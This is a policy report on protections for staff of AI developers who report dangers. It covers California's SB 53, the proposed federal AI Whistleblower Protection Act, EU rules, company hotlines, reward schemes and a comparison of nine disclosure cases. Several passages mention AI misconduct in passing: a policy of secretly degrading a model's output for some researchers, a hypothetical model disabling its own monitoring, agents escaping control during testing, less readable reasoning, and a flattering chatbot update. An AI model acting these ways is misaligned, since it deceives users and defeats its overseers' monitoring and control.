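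He is a critic of the draft, but his description of it is specific. He says that to halt the training of a model, the government would have to prove to a single federal court that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The Commerce Secretary would personally have to approve the case, and the judge would not have to defer to the regulator. Each order would last 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it, so keeping a model on hold for a year would take nine orders.

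The draft would also have overridden much of the AI legislation in California, Illinois and New York, including requirements to report incidents. One clause listed the states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text did not connect this clause to the part that overrode state law, so as written the states would have kept that power. Wiblin thinks the clause makes sense only if Anthropic meant to take that power away.

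He accepts that Anthropic had a reason to restrain the federal government. Some officials in the Trump administration were hostile to the company and might have used broad power over training to extract political concessions. He would instead let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. This seems a sensible compromise, since a judge could still stop a vindictive official, and the Commerce Secretary could no longer block every case by doing nothing.

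After heavy criticism online, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrode state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. By Wiblin's account, Anthropic had not offered to let states halt training or deployment, which was his main demand.

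### Do companies give way because they fear losing staff?

Wiblin calls the track record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" given how modest the effort has been. He credits both the companies' fear of losing staff and the many people inside them who want to do the right thing.

Some of Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits this. Besides the draft bill, it reversed a policy of secretly making Claude Fable 5 perform worse for people using it to develop frontier AI, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It also gave up much of the control over publication that it had reportedly wanted. According to Reuters' sources, its position was shifting by 8 October, before Reuters reported on the talks, so that report cannot have caused the first concession.

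Each of these concessions also has another explanation. The Fable policy affected researchers who were customers. A company that wants Congress to pass its bill needs allies, and Amodei had publicly promised evaluators their freedom weeks before the negotiations. The labour market provides only limited evidence that companies fear losing staff, since Hashim described Anthropic and OpenAI in June as hiring large numbers of talented people, including some who had criticised the industry. Companies might still fear losing a few dozen senior researchers whom economists could not replace.

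The pressure has also failed on matters that staff cared about a great deal. In 2024, OpenAI did not offer to make up the computing power it owed its Superalignment team, even after the shortfall was publicized. Including such cases would probably make the record look less remarkable. Fear of losing staff plausibly explains some concessions, especially at Anthropic, where many employees took their jobs because they worry about AI, but none of these cases separates that fear from the other reasons.

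If Wiblin is even partly right, METR has more bargaining power than its contracts give it. Anthropic can end METR's access, but it would have to explain the decision to employees who have been told to treat METR's staff as colleagues.

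## Laws and reporting channels for staff of AI developers

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law. A researcher who thinks her company's next model is dangerous often has no violation to report, because few laws govern how companies build models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that no single federal law covers all whistleblowers. Government employees are protected when they warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private-sector staff are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

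The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a warning about a training method that is dangerous but lawful.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main staff protections are for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, would probably not have qualified. Contractors do not qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the Legislature.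 Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing who could use the law.

A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger that arises from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

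Neither of the 2025 controversies over ChatGPT would have met this definition. The sycophantic update may have harmed many people, but not in a single incident, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, too few to meet the definition.

The employee may also report a breach of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks the law, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Staff outside the safety team can report a broken promise under California's older whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place. So a programmer who learns that her company skipped a test it had promised to run has better protection than one who thinks the test was too easy.

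SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

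Anyone covered can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. But protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for the belief, so an employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable may use the channel and still have no protection if her manager identifies her.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to block it while her case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. The law does not provide for damages set at a multiple of her lost pay, though she may seek remedies under other laws. Its civil penalty of up to $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million, applies to breaches of the safety and reporting duties, not to retaliation.

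### Who has to prove what

Under SB 53, the employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment, though the report need not have been the main reason. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not made the report.

Courts attach no number to that phrase, but suppose a judge takes it to mean 75 per cent confidence. If the judge thinks her report contributed to her dismissal, but sees a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she wins. She would lose if the company only had to show that this was more likely than not.

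The federal bill uses the same two steps, taken from an aviation whistleblower law. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under a financial whistleblower law with the same steps did not have to prove retaliatory intent.

The rule suits disputes in which a company may have had both a legitimate reason and a bad one for a dismissal, such as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026. If a court found that the researchers' protected warnings had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed an uncritical colleague for the same conduct.

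But the researchers would first have to show that SB 53 protected what they said. Mikita Balesni took his proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable to senior people at OpenAI, who are the kind of recipient the law covers. A court would still have to decide whether he had reasonable cause to believe that the designs he opposed created a specific catastrophic danger. The law would not protect his conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher.

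### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, whatever their job. It would protect them when they report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about such lapses.

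The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues think this suits the uncertain risks of frontier AI, and they note that courts have applied the same standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

The word "specific" still limits what the bill would protect. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and what kind of harm it would be. Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, but his estimate does not identify a model or a decision. An employee who reported that a particular model had learned to switch off its monitoring would have a much better case.

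Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee would not need to prove that her employer had broken the law. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says that good faith would be enough, but the bill requires a reasonable belief. Courts usually take this to mean that someone with the same knowledge and experience could have believed the same thing.

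A punished employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could take her case to a federal jury if she had no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. After two years without a $300,000 salary, twice her lost pay would be $1.2 million. If she put her chance of winning at one in three, the expected value of that sum would be $400,000. Some staff have far more than that in unvested equity, although a court might compensate them for losing it as well.

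The bill would bar employers from using contracts to remove these rights or to force employees into private arbitration. Transformer describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company. The bill covers only reports to officials and managers, so it would not have protected the book.

The bill has made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of it to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has jurisdiction over it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

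In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Whistleblower protections could also pass as part of the defence bill, whose contents lawmakers were still negotiating at the start of December.

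### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also protects reports of breaches of law, but more dangers count as breaches under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. A company that ignores a known danger may therefore break European law even if it breaks no American law.

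The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants, as well as people who help them make a report. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they may go to the authorities without telling their employer first. If an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm afterwards, the employer is presumed to have retaliated unless it proves that it had justified grounds. Under SB 53, she would also have to connect the report with the punishment.

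The European Commission opened an online reporting tool for its AI Office, which supervises these models, in November 2025. Staff can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. For the tool's first eight months, however, the directive did not specifically cover breaches of the AI Act, so people who reported them were protected only if the breach also fell under an area it already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

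Most staff of the leading developers work in the United States. They can send information to the EU's AI Office, but a European court may be unable to do much if their employer fires them for it.

### One danger, three disclosures

Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian developer finds that a new model keeps disabling its monitoring. She reasonably believes that the model, if released, could carry out a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. Her manager wants to release it anyway. She could report the problem to a more senior manager, to an outside evaluator such as METR, or to a journalist.

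| Whom she tells | Does SB 53 protect her? | Would the federal bill? | Would the EU directive, if the danger breaches the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | Generally not |
| A journalist | No | No | In some circumstances |

In the first row, if she had expected 20 deaths and little damage to property, SB 53's danger provision would no longer protect her, but the federal bill still would. SB 53 also requires that the colleague she told actually have authority over her or over the problem, while the federal bill requires only that she reasonably believe the colleague could investigate or act.

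The second row matters most for companies that now have METR's staff working inside them. An employee who answers METR's questions is protected only by her employer's permission. Among government testers, the AI researchers at the US Commerce Department appear to be "a federal authority" under SB 53, but they might not be the "regulatory or law enforcement agency" that the federal bill requires. Under that bill, she would be safer writing to a member of Congress, which it explicitly allows. Britain's AI Security Institute does not qualify under SB 53 or the federal bill. Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to evaluators who have a duty of confidentiality.

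The law has good reason to treat journalists differently from officials, because nobody can require journalists to keep a trade secret. But a report to an official may never become public. SB 53 exempts staff reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. An official can therefore ignore an employee's report with little embarrassment.

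If the attorney general does nothing, SB 53 does not protect the researcher for going public. The EU directive does protect public disclosure when the authorities have failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or when the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

### State laws and federal plans to override them

New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's general labour law probably matters more to employees. It already protects private-sector workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. Illinois, which also has a frontier safety law, broadened its general whistleblower law in a similar way in 2025. An engineer in a developer's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague in the same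 job in San Francisco.

Several federal plans would override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge the ones he considered onerous, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block states".

Congress could block state frontier safety laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build models. They later split it into 11 bills. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

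Senate negotiators discussed a similar restriction for certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The November elections make a complete override of state laws less likely, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has been rewriting the part on frontier models so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trump could still veto a bill.

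A federal override of state AI laws could weaken SB 53's staff protections even if it never mentioned whistleblowers. A ban on state rules about building models might not affect California's employment law. But if Congress removed a developer's duty under state law to follow its own safety framework, staff could no longer report a breach of that duty as a breach of California law. The Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on whether those were as strong as the protections they replaced.

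### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

Company policies can fill some of these gaps because they can cover every employee and less serious dangers. OpenAI was the first major developer to publish one, apparently in October 2024. Transformer gives that date, while AIWI gives October 2024 in one passage and April 2024 in another. The company opened its anonymous hotline in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026), and published a revised policy on 12 January 2026.

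OpenAI forbids retaliation and has a hotline that employees can use anonymously at any hour. The Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues" may go to the board's Audit Committee. OpenAI's summary does not mention a right to appeal to the board. SB 53 is stricter for catastrophic risks because it requires that reports made through the internal channel reach directors every quarter.

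The Security team also investigates leaks, and in September 2026 it questioned the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. Employees might reasonably hesitate to use a hotline if the people who look for leakers may handle their reports. AIWI also complains that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that the company could use attorney-client privilege to keep its investigations out of court.

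Anthropic's commitments were narrower than OpenAI's but gave staff a clearer route to the board. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage catastrophic risks, staff could anonymously tell a designated executive that the company was not complying with the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about that executive's conduct to the board. The channel covered breaches of only this policy, whereas OpenAI's hotline takes complaints about breaches of any law or company rule.

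Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish a full whistleblowing policy. AIWI later reported that Anthropic had shared details of the policy and promised to publish the rest, so OpenAI was still the only major developer that had published its complete policy at the start of 2026.

A written policy cannot show whether staff trust it. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not agreed to this by December 2025. A company might receive no reports because it has no problems or because its staff are afraid to report them, so the figures would be most useful alongside an anonymous staff survey. Koch also said that a developer he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

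### Paying people to report

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays whistleblowers for information. One proposal would create a federal whistleblower office for AI to receive reports, investigate them and reward people whose information proved useful. It would be modelled on the SEC's whistleblower office, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

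The reward would depend on the size of the fines. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would give at most $100,000 to $300,000, less than the roughly $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo had at stake. A single violation would also not pass the SEC's threshold. The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). At that rate, a 30-day breach could cost the company $30 million and earn the whistleblower $3 million to $9 million, enough to replace the equity of many employees.

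If the reward is a share of a fine, an employee who warns of a lawful danger would get nothing, because the company would not be fined. Such employees also have the least legal protection. The office could pay them from its own budget, but officials would then have to decide how much to pay for a warning about an accident that had not happened.

Rewards might also attract false or trivial reports. Suppose an office receives 100 reports a year, of which 20 are sound, and rewards double the sound reports to 40 and quadruple the others to 320. The office finds twice as many real problems if it can investigate all 360 reports, but only about 11, down from 20, if it can investigate just 100 and cannot tell in advance which are sound. The proposal therefore depends on whether the office has enough technical staff to sort the reports quickly. The SEC's rule of paying only after a successful case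 gives people little reason to invent a problem, but it does not stop reports from people who are honestly mistaken.

Companies also worry that reports will expose their trade secrets. OpenAI prohibits staff from revealing them except in legally protected disclosures, partly because, it says, its technology is important to national security. A confidential report to a government office is much less dangerous than a leak to the press, but the office would become a valuable target for spies, and its officials might later work for a competitor. The office could reduce these risks by having its investigators read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises.

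The effect on trust inside companies is harder to predict. Koch argues that good internal channels catch problems early and make staff more satisfied, but a large reward might tempt people to bypass them. It might also tempt them to delay, because with fines that grow by $1 million a day, an employee who expected 10 per cent of the total would gain $100,000 for each day she waited. The SEC partly addresses both problems. It can reduce an award for unreasonable delay and increase one for a person who used the company's own channel first. An employee who reports internally also keeps her place ahead of anyone who reported later if she goes to the SEC within 120 days. In a dispute about an AI model, 120 days may be too long, because the company could release the model in the meantime.

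## What the cases share and when disclosure led to reform

A law can protect an employee who reports a danger without ensuring that anyone deals with it. In the nine cases compared here, action took from a few days to many years, and some of the dangers have still not been dealt with. Most cases had more than one reason for inaction, so identifying the main one is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Who knew | Main reason for inaction | How it became public | Form of evidence | Who had power over the organisation | What changed | Did it last? |
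|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA: seals and foam | Engineers and managers | Misunderstanding, under schedule pressure | Two accidents and official inquiries | Memos, test results, testimony | President and Congress | New joint, new safety office | The joint did; the safety office weakened |
| GM: ignition switch | Engineers, lawyers and investigators, each in part | Nobody responsible | A family's lawsuit | Dismantled switches, emails | Regulator, prosecutors, courts | Recall, penalties, reporting programme | Recall yes; programme not publicly evaluated |
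| Facebook: Instagram and ranking | Researchers and top executives | Cost to engagement | Leak to a regulator, Congress and the press | Slides and memos | States and courts | Children's app paused; 2026 settlement | Settlement too recent to tell |
| OpenAI: exit agreements | Leavers; executives' knowledge disputed | Leavers' fear | A refusal to sign, then press reports | Signed contracts | Its own staff | Most terms dropped | Yes, as of mid-2026 |
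| OpenAI: flattering ChatGPT update | Some testers | Managers trusted user ratings over testers | Users noticed | Conversations anyone could check | Users, who could leave | Rollback, new tests | Partly; pressure for growth continued |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge account | Reviewers and managers | High threshold for calling the police | Press report after the shooting | Staff accounts, later some messages | Canadian governments and courts | Looser threshold | Outsiders cannot tell |
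| AI developers: warnings of 2026 | Staff and executives | Competition | Resignations and statements | Mostly opinion | Congress and White House | Voluntary accord, short training pauses | Little visible by early December |
| OpenAI: unreadable reasoning and three dismissals | Researchers and research leaders | Each company can wait for the others | Press reports and a letter | Disputed accounts | OpenAI's board, California | Limited outside assessments | Too recent to tell |
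| AI developers: limits on outside evaluators | Evaluators and developers | Evaluators' fear of losing access | METR's own report | Published terms of access | No regulator | Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings | Voluntary, so Anthropic could reverse it |

Six conditions might explain when reform followed: documents rather than opinion, an inexpensive remedy that could be checked, a named person responsible, a party able to impose penalties, harm that had already happened, and lasting attention. If each condition is present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. The cases can therefore show that a condition is not always necessary, or not always enough, but there are too few of them to measure how much it helps.

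### Evidence and remedies

In three of the cases, outsiders could check the claim for themselves. GM could hardly dispute the physical evidence about its switch, and OpenAI could hardly dispute the signed contracts in the case of its exit agreements. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, although no document had leaked. At Facebook, documents alone were not enough to bring reform, and the main changes came nearly five years later.

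The employees who warned of extinction in 2026 had little that outsiders could check. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, may have had better evidence. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they mention that Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of "Astra-class models" had become harder to monitor. Measurements of that change would let outsiders assess the danger without first deciding who was right about the dismissals.

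The low cost of the remedy helped bring about reform of OpenAI's exit agreements, but GM rejected a cheap change to its key. Organisations have also accepted very expensive remedies when they had little choice, as when NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and Meta agreed to pay $17 billion. A cheap remedy may also be the wrong one, as with Instagram's option to hide like counts.

Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a company has carried out the remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. But Altman had specifically promised access like an employee's, so critics could quickly compare the terms with his promise. Apollo Research, one of the four, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot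 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Boise State Public Radio reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. There is no sign yet that OpenAI has given them more access in response to the criticism.

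### Responsibility and power

Making someone responsible for a problem should help most when nobody already is, as at GM. Some of the best evidence comes from auditing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, searching about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. After a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud in October 2002, the share of cases that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The recent collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal may also explain part of the increase.

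Facebook is a counterexample, since its staff knew the decision on reshares was Zuckerberg's. Putting a named person in charge does little if that person understands the proposal and rejects it.

The best-supported condition for reform after disclosure is that someone is able and willing to impose consequences on the organisation. A presidential commission investigated NASA, prosecutors charged GM, states sued Meta, and Canadian ministers threatened OpenAI with new laws. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a partial counterexample because they delayed the company's work and no authority ordered them, but they lasted only weeks.

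Formal power may not be enough to change a developer. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 per cent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. The board had the legal authority, but the staff could threaten to leave, and Altman returned. When the exit agreements became public six months later, the staff had the same leverage and wanted the company to change. Employees can therefore put pressure on a developer, but they will not always do so in favour of caution. Kokotajlo, Leike and Aschenbrenner, who all later left OpenAI after disputes over safety or security, appear not to have signed the 2023 letter.

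California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may show how much pressure a state can put on a developer. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be

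80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a tiny sum beside the $900 million that GM forfeited. A court might count the violations differently. The state also wants it to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take any profits from misconduct, which could cost far more. OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

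### Harm and attention

People had died before NASA redesigned its joint, GM recalled its cars and OpenAI explained its looser rule for contacting the police. But reform did not always require harm. OpenAI changed its exit agreements although it says it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and Facebook paused work on Instagram for children before the product existed. AIWI's case list also includes Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was building for China. Google ended the project after employees protested and one of them, Jack Poulson, resigned and campaigned against it.

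In these exceptions, the company changed its paperwork or gave up a product it had not yet launched. To act on warnings about future AI, a developer would have to make a bigger change and slow down its main business before the feared disaster has happened. Even harm is not enough to bring reform, since drivers died for years before GM recalled its cars.

Lasting attention mattered in Meta's case, where reporters, state attorneys general and courts kept returning to the subject for five years. The reform of OpenAI's exit agreements needed much less of it, because once the company had released former staff from their promises, it could not easily bind them again. Physical repairs such as NASA's new joint are also hard to reverse. Reforms that depend on repeated judgement are more fragile, because managers who promise to listen to testers have to keep that promise at every launch, even when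 a competitor is ahead.

Somebody therefore has to keep checking on the company after the publicity ends, which was the job of GM's independent monitor. The White House accord has no comparable means of enforcement. Public concern is a poor substitute, because people can worry about AI without following whether a specific company has kept its promises. Almost two-thirds of Americans polled in October 2026 said AI was developing too quickly, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

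### Studies of many cases

Larger studies better show what usually happens to whistleblowers, though none covers AI developers well. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases and gave ranges where the sources were unclear.

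Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 per cent saw their careers harmed. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually took it outside. In at least 53 per cent of the cases, the organisation later had another whistleblower. That might mean its reforms failed, but most of the organisations were very large, and one with tens of thousands of employees may have several unrelated scandals.

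Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds they studied, more than auditors, the SEC or the press. Among employees whose names became public, 82 per cent (about 14 of 17 people, inferred from the percentages) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This is higher than Beri and Baker's figure, but both samples are small and the studies counted different things.

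Money seems to make employees more willing to come forward. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Such rewards are more often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and flatter management. They also found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than elsewhere, which is some evidence against the fear that rewards mainly attract false claims.

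By contrast, they found no evidence that the legal protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. Their data ended in 2004, which may have been too soon to see one. Still, the result is discouraging for laws such as SB 53 that protect staff without offering them money to report. The proposed federal whistleblower office for AI would offer rewards, but the healthcare evidence concerns fraud, where the government can recover money. It is weak evidence of whether an employee would report a dangerous model that breaks no law.

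Reports that stay inside a company may also do some good. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary by the same researchers, associated a one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal reporting systems with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over the next three years.

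The link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and behave better, and the researchers found that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Still, if the number of reports only reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. An AI developer that discloses a high number of internal reports may therefore deserve more trust than one that discloses a low number.

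AIWI's list of whistleblowing cases in AI and technology is the closest to the subject. AIWI found more than 70 cases and had published 22 by March 2026, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It claims that all six named cases had an impact on the company. But it counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a whistleblower who becomes well known almost by definition brings some scrutiny. AIWI credits only two cases, Haugen's and Kokotajlo's, with influencing new laws, and it concedes in its Substack announcement of the list that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and policy is unknown.

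AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not ask the companies to comment. The case studies are still useful for comparing what happened to each safety problem with what happened to the person who reported it. Lukasz Krupski's safety reports about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still out of work when AIWI described his case. Shane Jones complained publicly about violent and sexual pictures from Microsoft's image generator and kept his job. Microsoft updated some safety features but left the product on sale.

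### Why famous cases overstate success

A disclosure that leads to a recall or a resignation is much more likely to become famous than one that a regulator files away. Suppose 1,000 people each disclose a problem and 100 of the disclosures lead to reform. Suppose also that half of those 100 become famous, but only 2 per cent of the other 900 do. Then 50 of the famous disclosures led to reform and 18 did not, so reform followed 74 per cent of the famous disclosures but only 10 per cent of all disclosures.

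In general, if *r* is the share of all disclosures that succeed, *f* the chance that a success becomes famous and *g* the chance that a failure does, then

share of famous disclosures that succeeded = *rf* / (*rf* + (1 − *r*)*g*).

Famous cases alone cannot show how often disclosure leads to reform. Beri and Baker acknowledge that because every whistleblower in their sample had some success, they cannot tell how often whistleblowing works or what separates success from failure. They also suspect that their sample includes too few anonymous whistleblowers, since only 13 per cent had sought anonymity.

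In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. The true success rate is probably higher, because a tip can help investigators without earning an award, and awards often come years after the tip. Even so, an employee who has read only about Haugen and Kokotajlo will probably expect too much from a disclosure.

Studies of fraud have the same difficulty, because they can only examine who exposed the frauds that were detected. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed older frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this to estimate that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. If that holds for the companies in their earlier study, the employees who exposed 17 per cent of the detected frauds exposed only about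 6 per cent of all frauds at those companies.

Well-known cases also leave out problems that were fixed quietly. If an engineer reports a weak part and her manager orders a stronger one, journalists are unlikely to hear of it. Famous cases therefore make public disclosure look more effective than it is and internal reports look less effective. The nine cases compared here are all well known, so they share both biases. They are more useful for showing how a reform came about than for estimating an employee's chance of achieving one.

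### The defence from hindsight

The strongest defence of managers who did nothing is that the warning that stands out after a disaster may have been one of many when they had to judge it.

Suppose a company receives 200 safety concerns a year, of which 4 are serious. A review catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 196, or about 20. It has then flagged about 23 concerns, and the chance that any one of them is serious is

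3 / (3 + 19.6) ≈ 13 per cent.

A manager who dismissed every flagged concern would be right about seven times out of eight. The review would also clear about 177 concerns, one of them serious. If that problem later killed someone, the company would look negligent because it had a warning on file, even though it had reviewed every concern and most companies might have missed the same one.

A single ignored memo does not prove recklessness, and an objection does not always justify halting a launch permanently. This supports OpenAI's defense of how it handled the Tumbler Ridge account and, to some extent, the flattering version of ChatGPT.

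But a 13 per cent chance of a serious fault is high enough to justify a closer look. If one engineer spent two weeks on each flagged concern, investigating all 23, including the three serious ones, would take 46 weeks. If a second review were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, a concern flagged by both would have about a 53 per cent chance of being serious. Reviewers in one company often share assumptions, so the real increase would be smaller. In 2003, NASA's managers did not investigate further when engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing.

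Some repairs are worth making even if the concern is probably wrong. If a concern has a 13 per cent chance of being right, a company should act whenever the harm it would prevent is more than about 7.5 times the cost of acting. Spending $2.6 million on GM's keys was therefore worthwhile if the fault could do about $20 million of damage, which is not much for a fault that could stall millions of cars in traffic.

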